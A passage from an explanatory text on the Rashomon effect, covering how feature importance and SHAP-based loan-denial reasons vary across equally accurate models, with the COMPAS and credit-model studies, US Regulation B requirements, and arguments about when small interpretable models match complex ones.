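Nobody can check infinitely many models one by one, so for linear models and some more flexible related ones, Fisher and colleagues turn the search into a series of optimisation problems. These give outer bounds, which are sure to contain the range for the sample but may be a little too wide. The researchers left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

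### The Broward County study

COMPAS scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Outsiders cannot inspect its proprietary formula, but a public dataset records the scores it gave to defendants in Broward County. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS relies on race and sex, so they built models that predict its score for violent recidivism. The study does not measure what predicts reoffending itself, or whether a simple model could predict it as well as a complex one.

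The data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. Fisher and colleagues grouped race and sex as "inadmissible" variables, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" ones. They used 500 defendants to choose a class of flexible regression models, train a reference model and set the tolerance at 10 percent of the cross-validated loss. They then used the other 2,873 defendants to calculate how much models relied on each group of variables.

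| | Age, priors and felony charge | Race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 2.78 | 1.09 |
| Range over all good models | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Range with 95% bootstrap margin | 1.62 to 3.96 | 1.00 to 1.73 |

For the last row they repeatedly resampled the held-out defendants with replacement and recalculated both ranges, to allow for the luck of the sample.

On these defendants, scrambling race and sex raises the loss of a good model by at most 56 percent, while scrambling the admissible variables (age, priors and the felony charge) raises it by at least 77 percent. Every good model in the class therefore relies more on the admissible group. Ranking that group first is faithful to all of these models, stable and complete, so there is no trade-off here even though there are many good models. The same is true at any smaller tolerance, because removing models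 can only narrow the ranges.

The order is less certain for the population the defendants came from, because the two bootstrap ranges overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, though this overlap is not evidence that the order is reversed. A more direct check would be to subtract the upper end for race and sex from the lower end for the other group in each resample, and count how often the result is positive.

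The ranges also do not show whether good models rely more on race than on sex, or more on age than on prior offences. They don't even show that every good model relies more on the felony charge than on race, because the felony charge is grouped with age and prior offences, which might account for most of the group's reliance.

Applying the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on each group of variables exactly as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can verify this without the COMPAS formula. Even if the assumption holds, low reliance on race and sex would not show that the scores are neutral between demographic groups. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can partly stand in for race, since arrest rates differ by race for reasons other than crime, and scrambling race leaves prior convictions unchanged.

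### Reading two ranges together

The comparison of the two groups relied on a rule that works for any pair of variables. Suppose the lower end of the range for $j$ is above the upper end for $k$. Then for every good model $f$,

$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) \ \ge\ \min \mathrm{MR}_j \ >\ \max \mathrm{MR}_k \ \ge\ \mathrm{MR}_k(f).$$

All good models put $j$ first, and no reversal exists.

If the ranges partly overlap, a reversal is possible but not proved, because the lowest value for $j$ and the highest value for $k$ may come from different models. An example is the linear regression with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, with uncorrelated features, the coefficients as attributions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.015. Among the good models, the coefficient of $X_1$ ranges from 0.98 to 1.22 and that of $X_2$ from 0.78 to 1.02. These ranges overlap, but a reversal would raise the loss by at least 0.02,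 which is more than the tolerance. Lowering the coefficient of $X_1$ to 0.98 already raises the loss by the full 0.015, so the coefficient of $X_2$ has to stay at 0.9 in that model.

Overlapping ranges are a better sign of a reversal when the features are correlated. In this example, the ranges begin to overlap once $\varepsilon$ exceeds a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the increase in loss needed for a reversal. That fraction is half at a correlation of 0 and 95 percent at 0.9, so two highly correlated features have overlapping ranges but a fixed order only over a narrow interval of $\varepsilon$.

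Overlapping ranges do prove a reversal when one lies strictly inside the other. Suppose good models' reliance on debt runs from 1 to 5 and their reliance on income from 2 to 3. A model with a reliance of 5 on debt must rank debt first, because no good model has a reliance on income above 3. A model with a reliance of 1 on debt must rank income first, because every good model has a reliance on income of at least 2.

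### Partial orders

When ranges partly overlap, comparing the two attributions inside the same model can settle which feature ranks higher. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, do this for explanations of single predictions. They subtract the size of the second feature's attribution from the size of the first's and find the maximum of this difference over the Rashomon set. If this maximum is not positive, no good model ranks the first feature higher. In the linear example with $\varepsilon = 0.015$, the coefficient of $X_1$ exceeds that of $X_2$ by at least 0.027 in every good model, so this test settles a comparison that the separate ranges left open.

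Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if all good models agree on the order, and they leave out any feature that raises the prediction in some good models and lowers it in others. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs have no order. It cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences, because if every good model ranks A above B and B above C, every good model also ranks A above C.

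They tried this on the prices of 1,446 houses, with models that add up a separate curve or line for each of 15 features. For such models the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid, and a formula gives the extreme values exactly. They counted a model as good if its error was at most 200 dollars above the minimum. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the good models predicted anything from 40,000 to 83,000. No feature ranked above low overall quality or a very small first floor. The lack of a garage did not appear in the ranking, because the good models did not all agree on the direction of its effect. The best-fitting model counted it clearly against the price, so an explanation of that model alone would have listed it as a reason for the low price.

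The models agree in this example partly because of how Laberge and colleagues prepared the data. They kept only one of any two features with a correlation above 0.55, because they expected correlated features to make the models disagree more. That removed the most likely reversals before the analysis began. They also chose the tolerance by plotting how many statements the models shared at each level and picking a bend in the curve. This is sensible if the aim is a useful explanation, but it means the number of shared statements depends on a tolerance chosen partly to keep enough of them.

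Averaging over models, as Caraker and colleagues propose, can hide a disagreement that a partial order keeps visible. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features played symmetrical roles. At the point the researchers examined, four networks ranked one feature higher, while the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked the other higher. Averaging the attributions or the ranks produced a definite order, while the partial order left the pair unranked. Laberge and colleagues also prove that if the tolerance is wide enough to admit every model in the average, a partial order never contradicts those averages, though it makes fewer claims.

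A partial order is stable and does not contradict any good model. It lacks the third property, completeness, only for pairs that good models rank differently. If there are no such pairs, as with the two groups of variables in Broward County, it ranks everything.

### The Rashomon importance distribution

The comparisons so far use a fixed dataset, but a new sample from the same source would give a different Rashomon set, sometimes a very different one. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap resamples from one simulated dataset of 124 observations and computed the Rashomon set for each. The smallest set had ten models and the largest had more than ten thousand. They measured importance on a scale where 0 means that a model does not need the variable. In one resample, the range for one variable was −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models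 did not need it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the variable essential to every good model. Two researchers using the same method on different samples from the same source could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether every good model needs the variable.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore average over resamples as well as over models. For each resample $b$, they find the Rashomon set $R_b$ and compute the share of its models in which the importance of variable $j$ is at most $k$. The average of these shares is the *Rashomon importance distribution*:

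$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{|\{f \in R_b : \varphi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|R_b|}\right]$$

Every resample gets equal weight, no matter how many models it produces. Suppose a variable has no importance in 2 of the 10 models from one resample and in 1,000 of the 10,000 from another. The shares are 20 and 10 percent, so the distribution gives zero importance a probability of 15 percent, the average of the two. Pooling all the models would give about 10 percent.

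Researchers applied the method to human T cells to find which genes and chromatin patterns go with high expression of HIV RNA. It identified a gene called LINC00486, which nobody had previously studied in connection with HIV. This gives biologists a lead that is less likely to be an accident of one model or one sample, though it does not show that the gene affects the virus.

The distribution contains more information than a range because it gives less weight to a value found in only a handful of good models than to one found in thousands. These weights depend on how we count models. A set of trees may contain many near-duplicates, and each one counts in full. For models with continuous coefficients, Donnelly and colleagues replace the count with a volume, which can change if we parameterize the same models differently. The distribution also treats each variable separately, so, like model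 class reliance, it cannot show whether two variables with overlapping values ever rank in a different order of importance from one good model to another.

Donnelly and colleagues' guarantee that their method recovers a variable's true importance depends on the assumption that good models close to the real data-generating process in loss are also close to it in the importance they give the variable. They argue that this is realistic for linear models, among others. But when features are highly correlated, as in the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the models have to be extremely close to that process in loss before the guarantee is useful.

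### Finding the good models

All of these methods need the Rashomon set, or at least its extremes. For decision trees the search is enormous, since 20 yes-or-no features allow about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth 4. Two programs, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, can still list every good tree by ruling out whole families of trees that cannot be good enough. They penalize each leaf as well as each mistake, so "good" here means accurate and small. Listing every good tree takes a lot of time and memory when there are many features.

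*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a faster approximate method. At each possible split, PRAXIS uses a quick tree-building routine to estimate how well the two branches could do. If the estimate is over the budget for a good tree, PRAXIS discards the split. Otherwise it explores both branches, and if it finds a better tree than expected in one, it enlarges the budget for the other.

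On a COMPAS dataset with 44 features, PRAXIS found every good tree in 0.09 seconds, while SORTeD took 7.23 seconds and TreeFARMS took 65.08. On a customer churn dataset with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, SORTeD took more than 34 hours, and TreeFARMS did not finish. Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS's output with the exact set of good trees on 22 datasets, using five resamples of each. The lowest average recovery for any dataset was 98.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so PRAXIS must have found less than 95 percent of the good trees in at least one of that dataset's resamples.

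The missing trees may not be a random sample. When the quick routine does badly on a branch, PRAXIS can discard a split that a good tree needs, and other good trees that share the split may be lost with it. Heile and colleagues think that results based on the set are unlikely to change when so few trees are missing. This is reasonable for the Rashomon importance distribution, where 2 percent of the models can shift a share by at most about two points. But a single missing tree can falsify a claim that all good models agree. A range computed from an incomplete set can be too narrow but not too wide, so the ranges of two variables may look separate when they overlap in the full set. The outer bounds in the Broward County study are safer for checking such claims because they can be too wide but not too narrow.

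Even a complete list of trees leaves out other kinds of model. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extend the search to several model classes, including boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and linear models. They draw 8,000 combinations of settings for each class and look for those with a loss within 5 percent of the best. Fitting every combination would take a lot of computation, so their algorithm fits some and predicts the losses of the rest. At each step it fits the combination that would most reduce the uncertainty about which ones qualify. On average across their datasets, it identified the qualifying combinations more accurately than random sampling or the other search methods they tried.

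On COMPAS data, the wider search changed how important some features looked. Ewald and colleagues scaled importance so that each model's top feature scores 1. For one yes-or-no feature based on prior offences, most trees in the TreeFARMS set gave a value near 0 or near 1, while most models in the wider set, which covers several model classes, gave a value between 0.25 and 0.6. An analyst who looked only at trees would have concluded that the feature is either crucial or useless. The wider set is also incomplete, because each combination of settings yields only one fitted model, and it misses any good models that no combination produces.

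The TreeFARMS results also contain reversals. Importance ranged from 0 to 1 for two of the features based on prior offences. No other feature ranks above such a feature when it scores 1, but at least one does when it scores 0. Barring exact ties, each of the two therefore swaps places with some other feature. These trees were built for a classification task, not to imitate the COMPAS score, so they do not contradict the Broward County result. But an analyst who wants to rank the individual features faces a forced choice, even though the comparison between two broad groups of variables had a single answer.

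## Retrained credit models: different reasons for the same decision

The disagreements about recidivism concerned a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Someone denied a loan wants to know the reasons for one decision, and those reasons can differ between good models even when the models all reach the same decision.

Suppose an applicant has the same record as borrower 1, with late payments, high debt and a rented home. The debt rule and the late-payment rule both refuse her. Under the debt rule, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.6, so debt gets a SHAP value of 0.4 and the other features get 0. Under the late-payment rule, the baseline is 0.4 and late payments get 0.6. The two rules are equally accurate and each reason correctly describes its rule, but the main reason she hears depends on which rule the lender adopted.

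### How often the reasons conflict

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often this happens with realistic models. They used two credit datasets and one on car insurance, in which the bad outcomes were a missed payment, a serious delinquency and an insurance claim. For each dataset they trained logistic regressions and two types of neural network, trying 408 combinations of model and settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,224 models.

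They then compared models within two groups. The first contained the 36 models that best separated good from bad outcomes on validation data. They chose these models by rank and not by a fixed tolerance, so the group is only roughly a Rashomon set, as they acknowledge. For the second, they trained the best combination of model and settings 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed.

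Brunet and colleagues computed SHAP values for 1,000 people who were not in the models' training data, and compared every pair of models in a group. They counted a disagreement if the two models had different top three features by SHAP value, or the same three with different signs. They counted a contradiction if a feature in either model's top three raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other. The table gives the average percentages for the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from a sample of other people.

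| | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, best 36 models | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Disagreement, only the seed differs | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Contradiction, best 36 models | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Contradiction, only the seed differs | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Changing only the seed often changed the top three features, but it rarely changed whether a feature counted for or against someone. These contradictions were much more common among the best 36 models, which also differed in type, settings and training rows.

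The disagreement figures measure how often two models have different sets of top three features, not how often the *main* reason changes. Swapping the third and fourth features counts as a disagreement, but swapping the first and second does not. The 1,000 people also include many whom a lender would accept. When Brunet and colleagues set the cutoff to accept half the people, two models made different decisions for 4 to 13 percent of them. The choice of model therefore affected the explanation far more often than the decision.

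A simulation by Caraker and colleagues is closer to the applicant's situation. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features, then trained 25 boosted-tree models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent had a top reason that depended on the model. This apparently includes anyone for whom even one of the 25 models gave a different top reason, so two models picked at random would disagree less often. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. A lender that reported "income" as a single reason would avoid those switches, but it would tell the applicant less.

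### When a reason can change direction

Brunet and colleagues worked out when contradictions are possible in linear models. If every feature averages zero, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value. For a given applicant, the SHAP value can change sign between models only if the coefficient does, so a contradiction depends on whether the Rashomon set contains both positive and negative coefficients for that feature.

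They show that the range of possible coefficients widens as two features become more correlated. In the simplest case, both features have variance 1 and the loss is squared error with no penalty on the coefficients. If the best coefficient is $\theta$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the coefficients in the Rashomon set run from

$$\theta - \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}} \quad \text{to} \quad \theta + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

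With a best coefficient of 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.01, uncorrelated features give a range of 0.05 to 0.25, so the coefficient is positive in every good model. At a correlation of 0.9, the range is −0.08 to 0.38, and the feature counts in the applicant's favour in some good models and against her in others. Such contradictions arise most easily for features with small coefficients, but a feature like this can still be a main reason for the decision when the applicant's value is far from the average.

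### Agreement on the score is a poor guide

Brunet and colleagues tested whether a lender could identify the applicants with unstable reasons by checking whether several models give them similar scores. They used a standard measure of disagreement between predictions: the entropy of the average predicted probability minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The measure is 0 if two models both predict a 0.9 chance of default, and about 0.53 bits if one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9.

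On the credit card and car insurance data, this measure had almost no relationship with how much the explanations agreed, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. It was more useful on Give Me Some Credit, where the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.58, meaning that explanations agreed less where predictions also agreed less.

The weak relationship makes sense because a prediction depends on the model's output at one point, while an explanation depends on how the output changes as the features change. The applicant with late payments and high debt is an extreme case. Both rules predict default for her with certainty, so the measure is 0, but the reasons for the prediction are entirely different. A lender has to compute her reason under several models to find out whether it is stable.

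### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common instability is beyond a few chosen examples, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a dataset unstable if the models disagreed about the order of at least one such pair more than 10 percent of the time, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ordered the pair differently from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

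They describe 68 percent as a conservative lower bound because the test has low statistical power. If a pair's true minority share is exactly 10 percent, the test detects it only 32 percent of the time. (Elsewhere they give the power as about 60 percent, but their own calculation assigns that figure to a true share of 15 percent.)

Although the test has low power for a single pair, the result could still overstate instability across whole datasets. A pair with a true share of 5 percent, which should count as stable, has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had ten such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one crossed would be 54 percent. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances to be labelled unstable by accident. This could explain part of the gap between small and large datasets, although datasets with more features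 are also more likely to contain pairs that really are unstable.

The threshold also does not account for how important the features are. Two features that hardly affect any prediction can swap places and make the dataset count as unstable without changing any applicant's main reason. The survey shows that benchmark datasets commonly contain at least one unreliable comparison, but it does not show that 68 percent of lenders would give applicants unstable reasons.

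The preprint's credit examples differ widely in how often retraining changes which feature ranks higher. Its introduction suggests that income and debt-to-income ratio could each rank first in about half of retrained models. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.99 between the two, their order flipped only 8 percent of the time. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. These rankings cover whole datasets, so the reasons for an individual applicant's decision could still change between retrained models.

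### Do the models differ, or only their explanations?

Two explanations can also differ because SHAP usually relies on random samples. Brunet and colleagues ruled this out by using the same samples for every model, so that two identical models would get identical explanations. In Caraker and colleagues' check on a neural network, sampling noise was a minor cause of instability even with 50 background samples. Using 200 reduced the number of pairs it made unstable from 47 to 18.

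Even with the same samples, ordinary SHAP can test a model on combinations of features that no real person has. Everyone in the borrower table with late payments also has high debt, so a rule that predicts default whenever a borrower has late payments makes the same ten predictions as a rule that requires both late payments and high debt. For borrower 1, SHAP gives late payments 0.6 under the first rule, but gives late payments 0.4 and debt 0.2 under the second. The whole difference comes from how the rules would treat someone with late payments and low debt, and there is no such person in the data.

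Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should differ when models use different mechanisms for real cases, and stay the same when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. They test explanations with AXE, a method they introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). AXE takes the features an explanation ranks highest and tries to recover the model's prediction for one person from its predictions for others with similar values of those features. The more accurately it does this, the higher the explanation scores.

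The experiment used ten models built to deceive SHAP or LIME. (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs around it.) Each model based its decisions about real people on race or gender but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that these methods create, so their explanations would point to a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten models. Two other scores, which change the features and measure the effect on the prediction, failed to do this, one for three of the models and the other for seven.

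This is good evidence that AXE can detect deliberate deception, but ordinary retrained models pose a different problem. If two features are near duplicates, such as the thermometers in the heating example, either one predicts the model's output almost equally well. AXE would then score an explanation that names the feature the model uses nearly the same as one that names its duplicate. Strong correlation between features therefore makes reversals most likely and also leaves AXE least able to tell models apart.

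Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested ordinary models instead. Metamorphic testing is used when the correct output is unknown, and checks whether a program's outputs change as expected when its inputs change. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one on house prices and the other on wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15 percent of the best. That left 16 models for houses, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine.

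Spieker and colleagues found that SHAP ranked different features first for two models in only 10 to 12 percent of comparisons. In those cases, they changed the two features slightly and checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature. The expected difference in behaviour was absent 76 percent of the time in the housing data and 66 percent in the wine data. The researchers suggest that many differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than the models.

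The test itself may account for some of these failures. A nudge measures the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares the applicant's actual value with a range of other values. Boosted trees' predictions change in steps, so a nudge that crosses no threshold has no effect, even if the feature was decisive. The result casts doubt on whether every change in SHAP's top feature reflects a different strategy, but it does not show what share of the changes are spurious. The experiment also used no credit data and only 50 test cases per dataset.

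LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. Spieker and colleagues warn that this agreement may hide real differences between the models. An explanation method can always be made stable by making it less sensitive to the model.

### What US lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. Under the official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The commentary does not require any one method for choosing them. A lender may, for example, choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just qualified. These two methods can produce different principal reasons for the same person under the same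 model.

In a 2022 circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders still have to give principal reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the regulation.

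The requirement to describe the factors actually scored is a faithfulness requirement. It applies to the model the lender used and does not require the reason to stay the same under other models the lender could have used.

### Is the applicant owed a stable reason?

Some researchers think a reason is arbitrary if it depends on a random seed. Caraker and colleagues compare such a reason to a coin flip. Brunet and colleagues imagine someone who hears that her existing lines of credit counted heavily against her, and then learns that a trivially different model would have counted them in her favour. A practical worry is that the applicant could pay off her debt and be refused again because the lender has meanwhile switched to the late-payment rule.

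The opposing view is that the applicant is owed a true account of the model that refused her. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to show the differences between models, so in their view a reason that changes with the model is working as intended. Brunet and colleagues also acknowledge that unstable explanations may result from describing each model accurately.

Requiring stable explanations can even make the stated reason false. For the applicant with borrower 1's record, averaging the SHAP values from the two rules gives 0.3 for late payments and 0.2 for debt. A lender that used the debt rule but reported the average would tell her that late payments were the main reason, even though the debt rule doesn't use them. That would be hard to reconcile with Regulation B.

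Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that explanations need to be stable when we want to learn about real patterns in the world, but not when we only want to know how one model processed an input.

The argument relies on an idea from the philosophy of science that a result is more credible when several independent methods lead to it. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent. But models in a Rashomon set usually learn from the same data, so they can share the same mistake. If a lender's records understate the incomes of self-employed people, a hundred retrained models may all produce the same misleading reason. Agreement among such models is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than disagreement is against it. Hancox-Li leaves open how far the models count as independent.

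A refused applicant does not fit neatly into either category. She is asking about one decision, but Hancox-Li points out that people tend to hear an explanation of a refusal as a justification, and expect a justification to reflect something real about who repays loans. A data scientist would understand that the reason belongs to one model out of many. Hancox-Li writes that giving a member of the public that reason without explaining this would be "a form of miseducation".

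This objection works best as a criticism of what the lender leaves out. "Your debt was the main reason" is true of the debt rule, and it misleads the applicant only if she concludes that the data show debt to be the best ground for refusing her. The lender can correct that impression without changing the reason, by adding that an equally accurate model would have refused her because of late payments. The notice therefore involves a trade-off only if its main reason must also hold for the models the lender rejected.

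Even a faithful notice does not explain why the lender chose that model. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard, because a lender with many good models can pick the one whose reasons sound most acceptable, such as one that appears to give little weight to race or gender. The applicant cannot detect this from her notice, so an auditor would need to see which models the lender considered and why it chose the one it did. Showing applicants all the alternatives may not help much. Hancox-Li cites a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people could explore different explanations through an interactive tool, and most did not trust it.

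## A small model as accurate as a complex one: when many good models remove a trade-off

A refused applicant would hardly need SHAP values if the lender's model were small enough to read. A decision tree with seven leaves fits on a page, and anyone can follow its decisions. The same abundance of good models that produces conflicting feature rankings can also remove the expected trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, letting a lender use a small model without predicting less well.

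In the borrower example, the debt rule makes one error but is simpler than the error-free rule, which combines debt and renting. A lender has to choose between accuracy and simplicity at a tolerance of 0.05, but not at 0.1, where the Rashomon set includes the debt rule. In larger classes, too, a trade-off exists if the Rashomon set contains no simple model.

### The chance that a simple model is good

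Semenova and colleagues base their argument on the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. With a tolerance of 0.05, two of the three one-feature rules are in the set, so the ratio is 2/3. For classes with infinitely many models, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

Suppose that good models make up a share $r$ of a large class, and that the class also contains $N$ simple models that behave like random draws from it. Each simple model then has a chance of $1-r$ of not being good. The chance that at least one is good is

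$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

If $r$ is 0.001 and $N$ is 5,000, this probability is about 99.3 percent, so an accurate simple model almost certainly exists even though only one model in a thousand is good. With 500 simple models, the probability would be 39 percent.

For a class of 100,000 models with the same ratio, Semenova and colleagues require 5,156 simple models for a 99 percent guarantee, because it also allows for an unlucky training sample. Another list in their preprint understates the required ratio by a factor of about 100,000. It gives 0.000005 percent as sufficient for 1,000 simple models, but their formula requires about 0.5 percent.

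### Simple models are not random draws

Semenova and colleagues call the random draw "an artificial example". Real simple models resemble one another, so they can all be inaccurate on the same data. Suppose people default if they have high debt or rent, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Any rule that uses only debt or only renting is wrong half the time. The large class could contain thousands of accurate complicated rules and have a ratio close to 1 without containing an accurate one-feature rule.

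The measured ratios are also far too small for the argument. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for trees of depth 7 on 38 datasets, and the ratios they describe as large are around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent. At $10^{-37}$ percent, a 99 percent chance of finding a good model would require about $4.6 \times 10^{39}$ random draws. That is far more than the number of trees of depth 4, which is about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ with 20 yes-or-no features.

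These tiny numbers probably reflect how many useless trees the class contains. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, each predicting one of two outcomes. Only one labelling in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, or $2.9 \times 10^{-37}$ percent, gives every leaf the more common outcome among its training cases. A "large" ratio may therefore mean that between a few percent and a third of the trees labelled this way are good.

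A more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model whose predictions are within $\delta$ of its own, and changing the predictions by $\delta$ must change the loss by at most $K\delta$. The simple model closest to the best complex one then has an extra loss of at most $K\delta$, so it is in the Rashomon set whenever $\varepsilon \ge K\delta$. A larger Rashomon set can contain more good models that are far apart from one another, and because each has its own simple neighbour, there are more simple models too.

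Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness condition reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. Approximation theory gives only weak support for this when there are many features. For smooth functions of $d$ features, Semenova and colleagues cite a general bound on approximation error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of constant pieces, such as the leaves of a tree. With ten features, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many leaves. If a seven-leaf tree comes close to a complex model, the reason is therefore something about the data rather than a general ability of small trees to approximate any function.

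A large ratio is sufficient for an accurate simple model to exist, given random draws or closeness, but it is not necessary. Consider a class flexible enough to produce every possible set of yes-or-no predictions for 100 people. With a tolerance of 0.05, a good model may make at most five errors, so the ratio is about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ whatever the outcomes are, if we count each set of predictions once. If a single feature happens to determine the outcome, a one-feature rule is perfect despite the tiny ratio.

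The experiments fit this pattern. Logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines had training accuracies within about 5 percent of one another when the ratio was large. When it was small, the methods performed similarly in some cases but not in others.

### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why good models are so common in data about loans, crime and health. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. If each outcome flips with probability $q$, a model with loss $L$ has a new expected loss of

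$$q + (1-2q)L.$$

The gap in expected loss between any two models is therefore multiplied by $1-2q$. With $q = 0.3$, the expected loss of the combined rule rises from 0 to 0.30 and that of the debt rule from 0.10 to 0.34. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.04, so the debt rule is now good enough at a tolerance of 0.05. Flipping 30 percent of outcomes is a lot, but it is within the range of estimates that Semenova and colleagues cite for real datasets, 8 to 38.5 percent.

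Whether the trade-off has really disappeared depends on where the noise comes from. If borrowers default because of unforeseeable events such as losing a job, the combined rule really is only slightly better. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the combined rule is still ten percentage points better at predicting who actually repaid, and the errors only make its advantage look smaller.

The 2023 paper is also the source of Rudin's argument that noise makes large models overfit and leads analysts to switch to simpler classes. In the borrower example, flipping 30 percent of outcomes raises the variance of the debt rule's loss from 0.09 to 0.22, which makes the rule's performance on the training data a less reliable guide to new cases. On four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as the researchers flipped more labels. Across 19 datasets, good models made up a smaller share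 of the class as trees grew from depth one to seven or as linear models used more features. A tree with poor splits near the top has a huge number of deeper versions, and most of them are bad too.

The researchers also kept the model class fixed and added noise by flipping up to 25 percent of the labels in 12 datasets. They listed the good trees of depth 4 each time, and on average their number increased with the noise.

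That experiment used the share of wrong predictions as the loss, and squared error behaves differently. In the earlier linear example with two correlated features, a model's extra loss does not depend on the noise variance, so more noise in the outcome leaves the Rashomon set unchanged unless the analyst defines the tolerance as a percentage of the best loss. Semenova and colleagues prove that noise in the features, rather than the outcome, raises the ratio in ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. However, the volume of good models shrinks in that case, and the ratio rises only because the whole class shrinks faster. They acknowledge that the link between noise and an abundance of good models rests mostly on experiments.

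### A seven-leaf tree for loan default

Rudin and colleagues fitted two small models to the loan data that FICO had released for a competition on explaining black-box models. They say the competition's organisers thought that no interpretable model could be as accurate as a black box.

| Model | Size or structure | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7 leaves | About 72% |
| Sparse additive model | A score for each of 11 features | 72.3% |
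| Neural network | 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | Many trees added together | 72.3% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Small scoring models combined by another | 73.8% |

The accuracy of the last three models varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so the differences between the five mean little. A tolerance of one point would exclude the boosted trees, the seven-leaf tree and the neural network. Rudin and colleagues consider the most accurate model, the two-layer one, interpretable, so a lender gains no accuracy on these data by using an uninterpretable model.

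A good small tree can be hard to find even when one exists. CART, a tree-building program from 1984, chooses one split at a time and rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even when analysts run it repeatedly on different subsamples. A newer program that searches for the best tree overall took 8.1 seconds to find the seven-leaf tree.

The small tree can replace the boosted trees but cannot explain them, because two models that are each wrong about 28 percent of the time could disagree about anywhere from almost none to more than half of the applicants. Rudin and colleagues note that simplifying an already selected model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, since the simple model has to reproduce one particular function instead of noisy outcomes. This counts against the idea that trade-offs disappear once we fix the model. An analyst who has to summarise the boosted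 trees may have to give up some simplicity or accuracy, even though a lender who is free to choose among good models can have both.

### Rudin's argument against the Occam dilemma

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the *Occam dilemma*. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he judged trees by what CART could find, and that his other simple models were linear. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and carefully optimised trees. In an additive model, the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, whereas in a linear model it must change by the same amount with each year of age.

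Her main claim is that the Rashomon effect and the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not occur together, provided that the outcomes are noisy enough and the class of simple models approximates the complex one well.

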